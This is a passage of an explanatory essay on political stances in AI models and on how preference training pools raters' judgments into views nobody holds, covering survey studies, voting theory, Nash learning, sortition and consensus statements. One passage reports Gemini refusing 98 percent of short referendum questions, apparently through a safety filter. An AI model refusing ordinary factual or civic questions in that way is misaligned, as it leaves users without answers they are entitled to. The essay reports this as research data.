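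In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote on 2,701 Dutch parliamentary motions, 10,584 Norwegian ones and 2,480 Spanish ones. In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with conservative and far-right parties. The models were small or old; GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini were among the strongest.

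In the Dutch results, the models were level with progressive parties such as GroenLinks–PvdA and D66 on economic policy, but they were much more traditional on cultural questions, where they were closer to the Christian parties ChristenUnie and CDA. This combination is unusual but does have supporters, since ChristenUnie is known for combining traditional values with fairly left-leaning economics. The result could also be partly an artefact, because several models had low confidence in many of their votes, and a model that voted partly at random would probably land near the middle of both scales.

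### When a party's profile belongs to nobody

A model can agree with a party's majority on every question and still have a combination of views that no member shares. This would happen if the 13 voters in the earlier example all belonged to one party and the model gave their majority answer to each question.

For Spain, Chen and colleagues reduced more than 270,000 individual votes to one majority position per party on each motion. That probably does little harm in a parliament where party members usually vote together. It would matter more for a party's voters, who disagree much more often.

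Averages can even favour an answer that no member gave. Suppose half of a Swiss party's politicians answer yes to a Smartvote question and half answer no. Under Barmettler's formula, a model that answers yes scores 50 percent agreement, while a model that answers "rather yes" scores 69 percent, although nobody in the party chose that option. The formula squares the differences between answers, so large gaps lower the score heavily and a mild answer scores higher than a firm one when a party is divided.

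The same formula may help explain why Barmettler's two measures pointed to different parties. The models were nearest to the Green Liberals and Die Mitte on the map, but their direct agreement scores tended to be highest with the Social Democrats and Greens. A united party gets higher agreement scores than a divided one with the same average position. The map also captures only two thirds of the variation in politicians' answers, so parties that look close on it can still differ on many questions.

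### Left on one issue, right on another

An assistant's average position can hide its particular combination of views. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* tests whether the group closest to a model overall was also the closest on each of 23 topics. This held for 39 to 62 percent of topics, depending on the model. For example, text-davinci-003 was generally liberal but closest to conservatives on religion. The researchers called the result "a patchwork of disparate opinions" but noted that people can be inconsistent too.

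*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025) reports that the models' answers on each topic varied little and were strongly skewed, but that the skew changed at random from one topic to the next. If so, a match between a model and a social group on one topic would give no particular reason to expect a match on another.

Newer evidence suggests that models hold more consistent sets of views. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to 46 policy questions with those of 60,000 respondents to a US election survey. Every model was on the Democratic side overall. On eight issue areas taken separately, about half of the models' positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3 percent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Mistral Large, for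 instance, was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

These models gave more ideologically consistent answers than most Americans. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each answer as liberal or conservative and calculated how much each respondent's answers varied. The models' average variation corresponds to about 82 percent of answers on one side, almost the same as for strong partisans, compared with about 73 percent for the median voter.

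A model and a person can be equally consistent and still make exceptions on different issues. Someone who is liberal on everything except policing gets the same consistency score as someone who is liberal on everything except abortion, if both give the same number of conservative answers. Some people do hold views to the left of strong Democrats, though Aldahoul and colleagues note that they are a minority of voters.

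### Comparing a model with one person

None of these researchers reports whether any real person gives the same answers as an assistant on all or nearly all questions. Some have the data to check, including Aldahoul and colleagues, who had individual survey respondents' answers, and Barmettler, who published the politicians' answers alongside those of the models.

A fair way to compare a model with real people would be to find the respondent whose answers are closest to the model's, then compare that distance with the distance between a typical respondent and their own closest match. If the model's distance were much larger, its combination of views would be unusual even by human standards. Requiring an exact match would be too strict, because with 46 questions many of the 60,000 respondents probably don't match anyone else exactly.

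Researchers have compared people's complete sets of answers mainly in studies of simulated respondents, where a model has to answer as a particular kind of person. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) measures distances between these sets in two US surveys. All six models failed to reproduce real respondents at this level. The simulated people were too similar to one another, and some had sets of answers outside the range found among real people.

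Matching the totals for each question doesn't solve this. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in human ones. When the researchers adjusted the simulated answers to give each question the right totals, opinions on different issues were still more tightly linked than in the real public, by factors of about 1.5 and 2.4 in two cases. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that models reproduced a group's spread of answers much better than they predicted individuals' answers.

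The problem also appears in newer models and outside the United States. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* found the most exaggerated partisan patterns in GPT-6.1-Sol. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), GPT-6-sol's simulated public differed from the real one by an average of 31 percentage points per question, compared with 30 for the much older GPT-4.1-mini. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) found that simulated adults from Chile, France and Brazil had a much narrower range of policy preferences than real ones.

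For an assistant, answering as itself is a different task from imitating thousands of people, so its default answers could match a real person's even if it is bad at simulating a population.

### How much depends on the question

Some combinations of views that seem strange may come from how the questions were worded. One of the "neutral" Swedish prompts asked for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites an essay in favour. None of the six models mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals.

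On the scale from −2 to 2, the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 in favour of introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 in favour of repealing the Gender Recognition Act, an existing reform. The Christian Democrats and Sweden Democrats fully supported repeal but completely opposed a third legal gender. The models had probably just written in favour of whatever the prompt proposed. Anyone who took the texts as opinions would attribute to these models a combination of views that perhaps very few people hold.

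*MillStone* (2025) found the same tendency when researchers asked nine models directly about controversial issues. Every model tested on the full set of issues chose the "pro" side more than half the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 79 percent of the time.

The order of the options can matter even more. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* reports that 43 models tended to choose options in certain positions, such as the one labelled "A". Once the researchers randomised the order, the answers were close to random. A model that answers at random will look most like whichever group has the most evenly spread opinions, even though it shares no views with that group.

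Later models answer more consistently, but not consistently enough to have a fixed set of views. Aldahoul and colleagues changed the wording of their instructions and measured agreement with the original answers on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was about 0.7 for the 33 models that usually took a stance. For a model that supports about half of the policies, this means a new wording would leave about 85 percent of its answers the same and change about 14 of the 92. The model's overall political lean would remain, but it would no longer exactly match a real person's answers. Since people's answers vary too, a match should allow for some variation.

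The language of a question can have a larger effect. On the Swiss referendums, Llama answered yes 54 percent of the time in French and 94 percent in Italian. Mistral gave the same answer in all four languages on only half of the referendums. Two citizens of the same country who ask in different languages could therefore get opposite answers from the same assistant.

Changing who proposes a policy can also change a model's vote. Chen and colleagues added party names to the motions without changing the text. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini became less likely to support a motion when they attributed it to a right-wing party.

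A multiple-choice test can also force an assistant into a stance it would rarely express to its users. The OpinionQA models refused to answer as little as 1 to 2 percent of the time when they had to choose from a list, even though developers had encouraged some of them not to take sides. Several of Aldahoul and colleagues' models declined to take a position when the prompt asked them to answer "as an LLM" instead of as a voter.

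These problems affect comparisons between models less than they affect exact bundles. Barmettler cites a 2026 study by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model accounted for over 90 percent of the variation in political scores and phrasing for under 2 percent.

### Where the stances come from

If an assistant does have a view that no real person holds, possible causes include its pretraining text and the pooling of raters' judgments. The base models in the OpinionQA study expressed views closest to those of moderates, people on lower incomes, Protestants and Catholics. The researchers suggest that these models resembled one another because they had learned from similar pools of internet writers. OpenAI's models with further training were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people, who resemble the raters OpenAI described for InstructGPT. But the researchers caution that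 OpenAI may have used different raters for its commercial models.

Aldahoul and colleagues compared base and assistant versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The base versions were mostly near the political centre, with a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. The assistant versions were close to strong Democrats and much more consistent. Later training therefore seems to be the main source of the Democratic lean, at least in these three families. It also made the models' views less mixed, though we might have expected pooling people's preferences to produce a stranger combination.

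The comparison can't isolate the effect of raters, because this later training also includes example answers chosen by the developer. Barmettler considers preference training the leading explanation for the models' similarity, and argues that pretraining is less likely because Chinese and Western models gave such similar answers in German. But Chinese and Western developers may have pretrained their models on much of the same German text. Some models may also have been trained on the outputs of others, which Liu and colleagues showed can pass on a political lean.

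Developers can also shape an assistant's stances through written rules and deliberate choices. GPT's many balanced texts may reflect a policy of neutrality more than balanced views among its raters. Gemini refused to answer 98 percent of the short German referendum questions but only 13 percent when it was given the full official text. That difference looks more like the effect of a safety filter than of an opinion.

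Grok differed from the other models in the Swedish study mainly on migration, crime and gender, where it was more conservative. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the study's researchers, points out that Elon Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own political views. To the extent that Grok's stances follow his wishes, at least one real person holds them, regardless of its raters' views.

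To trace a particular stance to pooling, researchers would need the raters' individual choices and copies of the model from before and after preference training. They had both in the experiments with known mixes of opinion but neither in the studies of commercial assistants.

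## Is a view that nobody holds a bad view?

Whether a view that nobody holds is a bad one depends on the raters' role. If they stand in for the designers, a good result is one the designers endorse. If they supply evidence, a good result is an accurate one. If they represent the public, a good result is one the public has some reason to accept as its own. A view that nobody holds can please the designers, and can even be more accurate than anyone's opinion, but it is hard to present as the public's.

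### Raters as stand-ins for the designers

When raters just extend the designers' judgment to new cases, only the designers need to endorse the assistant's view, and it doesn't matter whether any rater holds it. Coyne argues that designers who think a rater got a case wrong have no reason to defer to that rater.

Coyne thinks this role suits matters of style, such as whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product addresses people. On political questions, the same role lets a few designers decide, though nobody chose them to do so.

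Even designers may not endorse an unheld view, because they may never have noticed it. They can check one answer at a time, but a bundle of views is spread across many conversations. Their instructions to raters can also be unclear. Coyne classes OpenAI's InstructGPT project as mainly an extension of its researchers' judgment, yet the instructions asked raters for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers without explaining whose idea of harm counted. Some raters may have applied what they took to be company policy, others their own values or their community's standards. That mixture could produce a stance that neither the raters nor the designers would defend.

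### Raters as sources of evidence

Visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess how much an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, reported that the median of 787 guesses was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's papers and found small errors in both figures. The median was 1,208 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,197, exactly the average guess. Individual guesses were much less accurate. A quarter were 1,162 pounds or less and another quarter were 1,236 or more, so at least half were wrong by 35 pounds or more.

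Somebody held each of these pooled figures as a view. At least one visitor had guessed the median, and another won the competition by guessing exactly 1,197. But as Econlib (2007) points out, an average, unlike a median that somebody guessed, can be more accurate than every individual guess. If two people guess 1,150 and 1,250 pounds and the ox weighs 1,200, the average is exactly right although neither of them believed it. So on a question of fact, a midpoint that nobody holds may be the best estimate available.

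Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, gives a similar result for yes-or-no questions. It assumes that people judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one person, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each person is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote among three people is right 65 percent of the time, and among 101 people about 98 percent.

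Someone always holds the majority's answer to a single yes-or-no question, but there may be nobody who holds all of its answers to several questions. Suppose the same 101 people judge 20 unrelated questions of fact. The majority has about a 65 percent chance of getting all 20 right, while the chance that even one of the 101 people does so is less than half a percent. Almost certainly, nobody would hold the correct set of answers, though everyone would do well to adopt it.

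The people at the livestock show came unusually close to meeting the theorem's conditions. Galton noted that the entry fee deterred jokers, the prize encouraged effort, and many of the competitors were butchers or farmers. Raters may not meet either condition. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 is wrong about 98 percent of the time. A rater with no settled opinion who picks at random adds no information. And if raters make the same mistake because they follow the same news or read the same instructions, adding more of them won't correct it.

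The theorem also needs a correct answer for people to find, such as the ox's weight, which could be checked by weighing it. Coyne concludes that raters' judgments should not be treated as evidence when reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. Whether voting should be compulsory looks like such a question. Someone who believes in moral facts could still apply the theorem to it, but would need reason to think that most people are better than chance at finding those facts.

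Raters can also supply evidence about what a community thinks, and in that case reporting a view that nobody holds is a mistake. If half of a town wants no fine for non-voters and half wants a fine of 100 dollars, it is false to report that the town wants a fine of 50 dollars. It is also false to report a narrow majority's view as everyone's, even though many people hold it.

Harm also needs separate treatment. Coyne cites the argument that often only people in a given situation can foresee how a decision will hurt them. A single objection may therefore be the best evidence collected, and averaging would give it little weight.

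### Raters as representatives

Coyne recommends treating raters as representatives when deciding whether an assistant should take a stance on a political controversy. Their judgments then count, correct or not, because of whom the raters represent. A view that no rater or member of the public holds is hardest to defend here, because the developer can't say on whose behalf the assistant expresses it.

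A set of views that nobody holds in full is easier to justify than a single view that nobody holds, because a majority may have supported each view in the set. Coyne notes that people often think majority rule gives the losers a reason to comply, particularly when they vote on many issues and can expect to win some of them.

The 13 raters from the earlier example did win on some questions. The table shows how many of them agree with RDD, the bundle none of them holds, on three, two, one or none of the questions. It compares this with DDD, RDR and RRD, the three most popular bundles, which have the same figures as each other.

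| Bundle | Agree on three | Agree on two | Agree on one | Agree on none | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDD | 0 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 21/13, or 1.62 |
| DDD, RDR or RRD | 3 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 20/13, or 1.54 |

RDD has the highest average agreement, as the winner of a question-by-question vote always does, but it leads by only a thirteenth of a question per rater, and the distribution of agreement matters more.

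A developer who wants to keep raters from losing heavily has reason to pick RDD, which leaves fewer of them with one win or none. A developer who wants the assistant's position to have committed supporters could pick DDD, but would have to explain why the three raters who hold DDD should prevail over the three who hold RDR or the three who hold RRD.

Counting agreements also assumes that people judge each question separately. Brams and colleagues describe voters who deliberately pick a president from one party and a Congress from the other, and legislators who would accept either all of a set of amendments or none of them. Similarly, a rater who holds DDD might support a lower voting age only if voting is compulsory. RDD matches that rater on two of the three questions, but it drops compulsory voting, without which the rater would oppose the lower voting age.

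Members of a parliament also normally know what they are approving, since they can read a bill that combines many compromises and vote it down. Raters compare answers a pair at a time and never vote on the combined set of views that results. People sometimes endorse a compromise statement once they have read it, and it then becomes a view that someone holds, but ordinary preference training doesn't include a step where people read and endorse the result.

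### Splitting an amount and splitting a principle

Compromise is easiest to defend when people disagree about an amount. In a follow-up letter, Galton (1907) proposed that juries use the median to set damages and that councils use it to set grants. He objected that the average gives power to "cranks" in proportion to their "crankiness" (quoted in *Statistical Investigations*). Both methods give a meaningful answer for a tax rate. Someone who wants 20 percent and someone who wants 40 percent will probably both prefer 30 percent to the other's figure.

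Dietrich and List explain that averaging requires a numerical scale whose units aren't arbitrary. If experts could equally well rate an earthquake on a linear or a logarithmic scale, the average of their ratings would depend on which scale they used. The median requires only an order from low to high. Conflicting principles may have neither a scale nor an order, since nothing lies halfway between the claim that the state may force people to vote and the claim that it may not.

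In *Law's Empire* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described what he called checkerboard laws, which can look like a halfway point between two sides. Crowe, in *Dworkin on the Value of Integrity*, quotes Dworkin's best-known example, in which a divided parliament makes abortion a crime for women born in even years but not for those born in odd years. Each side might prefer this law to total defeat, and each legislator might vote for it in good faith to give their own values as much effect as possible, but most people find it unacceptable.

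Dworkin argued that the principle that justifies one half of the law condemns the other half. He thought a state should act on a single coherent set of principles even when its citizens disagree about which principles are right. Waldron (2019) explains in *The Rise and Decline of Integrity* that Dworkin took this idea from personal morality, where we admire people who stick to their principles even if we don't share them. Waldron doubts that the comparison explains why integrity matters in politics. The comparison may suit an assistant better than a state, because an assistant's answers all appear to come from a single speaker.

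The objection applies to bundles that contradict themselves, such as accepting both conditions for compulsory voting but rejecting compulsory voting itself, and to some midpoints between principles. It doesn't apply to RDD, because one person could consistently oppose compulsory voting and support both a lower voting age and public funding of parties. In *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, Marmor (2004) counts a set of laws as morally incoherent if no single rational moral agent could justify all of it. Many unheld views would pass this test, because somebody could hold them even though nobody does.

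Marmor thinks the fault of checkerboard laws is that they treat people differently for no good reason, not that they lack coherence. A minimum voting age also sorts people by date of birth, and the exact age is arbitrary, but there is a good reason to draw the line somewhere. Westmoreland likewise rejects the claim that only integrity can explain what is wrong with checkerboard laws. Crowe does value integrity, but as a means to something else. Someone who drafts a policy paper for a party should make it consistent with the party's platform, because the party has asked for a paper that its platform supports. By that reasoning, an assistant's stances need to fit together if its developer has adopted principles for them to follow.

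Marmor's main argument is that fully coherent laws would be bad for a divided society. They would have to follow one moral outlook, so one side would win everything. Actual laws are a patchwork because parties bargain, different bodies share power, and new governments leave much of their predecessors' work in place. Marmor regards all three as signs of a healthy democracy, and argues that a party that never has to compromise has too much power.

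This is a good defence of political compromise, but only part of it carries over to preference training. Marmor defends the patchwork because it comes from opponents who can block a law, demand something in return or win the next election. Raters can't do any of these things. Training may produce a similar mixture of positions, but no rater has conceded anything to another or agreed to the result.

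Besson (2003), in *Four Arguments Against Compromising Justice Internally*, develops a distinction from Dworkin's work that we can use to decide which midpoints are defensible. In an external compromise, some independent principle explains where the line falls. People who value the freedom to pass on property and people who value equality might settle on an inheritance tax that takes part of each estate, which gives both values some weight. In an internal compromise, no such principle explains the exceptions, as when a law permits abortion only for women with blue eyes. Besson considers internal compromises second best at most.

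The same distinction separates two possible midpoints on compulsory voting, though perhaps nobody holds either view. A law that requires people to vote but sets no penalty could rest on the principle that voting is a duty the state should declare but not enforce. A law that requires only people born in even-numbered years to vote is a checkerboard, because no principle could support it.

### Who answers for the view

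People who hold a view can explain why, respond to objections and change their minds. An assistant can produce arguments for almost any stance, but those arguments may not be why training favoured it. Nobody recorded the raters' own reasons. This problem affects midpoints and bundles that nobody holds, because no rater had reasons for the whole position. It also affects stances built on unsettled opinions.

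Developers could answer for the view instead, but how clear that duty is depends on the raters' role. Coyne argues that responsibility stays with the developer when raters only extend its judgment, and spreads out more when raters supply evidence or act as representatives. In the worst case, nobody is responsible for the harm an answer causes. Coyne also warns that a company may present decisions as the work of independent raters while keeping much of the control, which is close to what Rubel, Castro and Pham call "agency laundering".

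When nobody holds a view, it is easier to avoid responsibility for it. The company can say that the raters decided, and every rater can truthfully say that they never held the view. If the company instead publishes the view, gives its reasons and accepts criticism for it, the company is answerable, even though the view came from pooling the raters' preferences.

A view that nobody holds matters more when it comes from an assistant with many users. A columnist with unusual opinions competes with many other columnists, while a popular assistant may give the same answer to very many people. If enough of them adopt the view, it will look ordinary in a later survey, but that would not show that it was reasonable to spread.

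Widespread copying would also weaken the evidence that crowds provide. Suppose people are right 60 percent of the time when they judge for themselves, but copy the same assistant one time in five. Whenever the assistant is wrong, each person's chance of being right falls to 48 percent (80 percent of 60 percent), so the majority of a large group will probably be wrong too. The group is then hardly more reliable than the assistant. This would happen whether or not anyone already held the assistant's view. Repeating a common view to everyone could also make a divided public seem more united than repeating an odd one would.

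### Can a group hold a view that its members don't?

Some philosophers would say that a group can hold a view that no individual holds. Margaret Gilbert argues that a group believes something when its members jointly commit to believing it as a body. In one of her examples, a poetry discussion group settles on an interpretation of a poem, and members then speak and argue on that basis even though perhaps none of them personally finds it convincing. A member who contradicts the interpretation without explanation can expect a rebuke from the others.

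List and Pettit reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In their example of the three employees, described earlier, the group's judgments commit it to giving up a pay rise, although every employee opposes this. In their later book *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that a group can count as an agent with attitudes of its own if it is organised to form consistent judgments, act on them and correct them. Its attitudes on a particular question can differ from those of its members.

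Jennifer Lackey objects in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) that accounts of group belief based on joint acceptance can't distinguish a group's beliefs from its lies. Suppose the directors of a tobacco company all know that smoking is dangerous but agree, for profit, to adopt the position that it is safe. If joint acceptance were enough for belief, the company would sincerely believe that smoking is safe, and its advertisements saying so would not be lies. Lackey therefore requires that a significant share of the members who matter to the group's decisions believe the claim, and that their grounds for it fit together. On her account, a group can't believe something that none of its members believes.

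An assistant's raters don't count as a group that holds a view even on the more generous accounts, so their case doesn't depend on this dispute. They mostly work separately and make no commitment to one another. They have no procedure for noticing when their combined choices conflict and no way to correct the result. Unlike Gilbert's poetry readers, who can all say what their group's interpretation is, the raters may never learn what stance their choices produced.

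The company that trains the assistant is a better candidate for holding the view. Its staff can discuss a stance, adopt it as company policy and revise it when someone finds a contradiction. On Gilbert's account, or on List and Pettit's, the company could then hold a view that none of its employees holds. Lackey would still want to know whether anyone there believed it.

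## Would a fairer way of combining raters' judgments help?

A better voting rule would stop some views that nobody holds from winning, but others would still win, because majorities can prefer such a view to every alternative. Asking people to read and approve a combined statement is more promising, since the statement can then gain supporters.

### Training as a contest

Maximal lotteries, a voting rule from the 1960s, use only the results of head-to-head votes. The rule gives each answer a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat it on average. To see how it works, suppose nine raters rank three answers about compulsory voting:

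| First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for non-voters | A law without penalties | No law | 4 |
| A law without penalties | No law | Fines for non-voters | 2 |
| No law | Fines for non-voters | A law without penalties | 3 |

Of the nine raters, seven prefer fines to a law without penalties, six prefer a law without penalties to no law, and five prefer no law to fines. Each rater's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Standard training would favour fines, which win 11 of their 18 comparisons while the other two answers win eight each, even though most raters prefer no law to fines.

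Now imagine a game in which two players each choose an answer in secret and a randomly chosen rater picks the better one. A player who always chooses the same answer will lose on average to an opponent who notices. The safest strategy is to choose fines with probability 3/9, a law without penalties with probability 1/9, and no law with probability 5/9. Its average lead, in votes, is zero against each answer:

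- against fines: (1/9 × −5) + (5/9 × 1) = 0
- against a law without penalties: (3/9 × 5) + (5/9 × −3) = 0
- against no law: (3/9 × −1) + (1/9 × 3) = 0

These probabilities are the maximal lottery.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) turned this game into a training method. Engineers replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers beat an opponent's more often. According to Halpern and colleagues, engineers typically build the opponent from earlier versions of the assistant, and a penalty again limits how far the assistant drifts from the starting model.

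Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that this kind of training aims at the maximal lottery, and tried it on a small model, Gemma 2 2B. They trained the model on 2,048 simulated comparisons and asked it to name a favourite colour. When simulated majorities preferred the first colour to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, all by equal margins, the model gave each colour about a third of the time. With RLHF, it gave one arbitrary colour every time.

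In another test, three fifths of the simulated people ranked blue first, red second and green third, and the rest ranked red first, green second and blue third. RLHF made the model answer red, although most of the people ranked blue first. When the researchers removed green from the options, RLHF made the model answer blue. The model trained on the game answered blue in both cases.

A maximal lottery does not represent minorities in proportion to their size. If sixty raters favour compulsory voting and forty oppose it, the answer in favour gets all the probability. The rule mixes answers only when no single answer beats or ties with all the others.

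### How much satisfaction can training lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compared training methods by how much value users could lose under each. They assumed that each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any assistant could achieve to the average value the trained assistant achieves. A distortion of 2 means that users might get, on average, only half the value they could have had.

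The results depend on how reliably people pick the answer they value more. Gölz and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry formula for each user separately, with a number *s* for how sharply the user's choices follow their values. For Nash learning, distortion is

(s / 2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

Without a drift penalty, RLHF simply picks the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most the square of that figure.

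| *s* | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF's true worst case may be better than its upper bound, but for large *s* it is at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's. Both methods do worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who almost always picks the better answer reveals little about how much better it is.

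If each user supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee less distortion than Nash learning. Gölz and colleagues describe a case where a small minority values one special answer at 1 and the others at 0, while everyone else slightly prefers any other answer to the special one. With the right group sizes, every pair of answers splits users evenly. The special answer has by far the highest average value when *s* is large, but the comparisons don't distinguish it from the rest.

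The gap between the methods grows when a penalty keeps the assistant close to its starting model. Suppose most users love answer C, mildly like A and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority likes only B. If nearly all comparisons involve C, the minority's votes can give B a higher reward than A. This error is harmless if the assistant can answer C. But if the starting model hardly ever produces C and the penalty keeps C rare, RLHF will choose B even though nearly everyone prefers A. In such cases RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with *s*, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same.

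These are worst cases, so we can't infer from them how much satisfaction people lose with real assistants. Distortion also measures only satisfaction, not whether anyone holds the assistant's view. In the example with 13 raters, nobody holds the bundle RDD, but it has the highest average agreement. If raters value every matching stance equally, a method with no distortion would choose RDD.

### The unheld bundle still wins

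Nash learning would also choose RDD, because RDD is the Condorcet winner among the 13 raters. The table shows how they would vote between RDD and each alternative.

| Rival | Prefer RDD | Prefer the rival | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDD, RDR or RRD | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| DDR, DRD or RRR | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| DRR | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The maximal lottery gives RDD all the probability, because any lottery that sometimes picked another bundle would lose on average to one that always picked RDD.

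The drift penalty would soften this result. If the starting model was equally likely to give each of the eight bundles, and engineers weighted winning comparisons ten times as heavily as staying close to that model, the assistant would give RDD about 20 percent of the time. If they weighted winning a hundred times as heavily, it would give RDD about 89 percent of the time. But a strong penalty mostly preserves the starting model's views, which may not match any rater's either.

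Nash learning removes some views that nobody holds. In the earlier example where four of seven raters held DDD, Borda scoring favoured RDD, which nobody held, but a maximal lottery would choose DDD. Nash learning is also less affected by repeated options. Adding six rewordings of DDD to the 13 raters' options changed the Borda winner, but RDD would still beat every copy. Halpern and colleagues point out that exact copies never affect a maximal lottery in this way, although answers that differ even slightly can.

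### Protecting the worst-off group

Developers could also prioritise the people an assistant serves worst, instead of maximising average satisfaction or following majorities. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes training an assistant to do as well as possible for whichever group is least satisfied. In a small test with a majority and a minority, one group preferred positive sentiment and the other preferred short responses, and the trained model wrote text that was both positive and short. It could satisfy both groups because their preferences were compatible, but an assistant can't both support and oppose compulsory voting.

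With the 13 raters, the outcome depends on how we define the groups. If raters who hold the same bundle form a group, and the assistant must pick one bundle, the rule chooses DRR because everyone agrees with it on at least one question, while every other bundle leaves at least one rater with no matching stances. One rater holds DRR in full, but it takes the minority's side on all three questions.

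Suppose we instead divide the raters into the six who support compulsory voting and the seven who oppose it. RDD matches the supporters on an average of 1.33 questions and the opponents on 1.86. Every other bundle matches at least one group on an average of 1.14 or less, so the rule that protects the worst-off group now selects RDD, which nobody holds.

Such rules also depend on how strongly people feel, which ordinary comparisons don't record. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per rater can't supply this information, but two can under certain conditions.

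The guarantee for Nash learning covers only the average across all users, so a particular group may do much worse. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a version that extends the guarantee to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

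This method gets its results by giving different groups different answers, so it goes beyond the averaging response. It also works best when a group's members share a favourite answer. If the 13 raters were a single group, the method could not tell them apart, and RDD would win again.

### Choosing raters by lottery

Besides changing how they combine judgments, developers could change whose judgments they combine. Citizens' assemblies often use sortition, which means choosing members by lottery while making sure the group matches the population on characteristics such as age and education. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) applied sortition to the PRISM dataset in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*.

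They set quotas for seven characteristics, including religion, ethnicity and employment, to match the adult population of the United States. They then trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on four sets of ratings:

| Training set | Raters | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Everyone, weighted by their chance of selection for a panel | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| PRISM's own representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 |
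| One panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 |

The researchers tested the models using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on for an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers. The model trained on the panel came first, followed by the models trained on the US sample, the weighted ratings and the unweighted ratings. The original model came last. The order was the same for smaller Llama models.

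In direct comparisons, the panel's model beat the model trained on everyone 61.8 percent of the time and the US sample's model 57.6 percent of the time. The model trained on weighted ratings beat the unweighted one only 52.0 percent of the time.

The small advantage from weighting may be the better guide to what representative raters add. Sana and colleagues prove that the training objective with weighting equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw. The panel's larger advantage must therefore have another source, such as luck in the draw or repetition of a small dataset. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model saw each comparison about 20 times, while the model trained on everyone saw each one twice. But the models ranked in the same order when Sana and colleagues used fewer steps for the two smaller datasets. Even the benefit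 of weighting may not come only from demographics, because the weights also stopped people who made many comparisons from counting more than others.

Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part in PRISM from the United States. The panel matched the country's demographic proportions, but many members may have different political views from Americans with the same demographic characteristics.

Better recruitment can reduce the risk that a stance is common among raters but rare among the public, but it does not change what happens when the raters' judgments are combined. If the 13 raters held the same views in the same proportions as a country's population, RDD would still win, and nobody in the country would hold it. The raters also never met or discussed anything, unlike the members of a citizens' assembly.

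### Statements that people read and approve

Some systems write a compromise and then ask the people involved whether they agree with it. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022), researchers at DeepMind recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and placed them in 746 small groups. Members wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model wrote 16 consensus statements, and a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each one, based on the opinion they had written. The system showed people the statement with the highest predicted average agreement.

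In one of the published examples, three participants gave their views on lowering speed limits. The first wanted some lower limits in built-up areas but was happy with the faster roads, the second wanted lower limits because of pollution and deaths, and the third thought the limits were mainly fine. The model generated a statement that current limits were appropriate, but that there should be stricter enforcement near pedestrians and more public education about driving too fast. None of the three had mentioned education, and two wanted at least some limits lowered, so the statement as written was a view none of them had expressed.

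People often agreed with such statements anyway. When members of a group disagreed about a question at the start, all of them at least "somewhat" agreed with the same statement 41 percent of the time. Participants also preferred the model's best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65 percent of the time.

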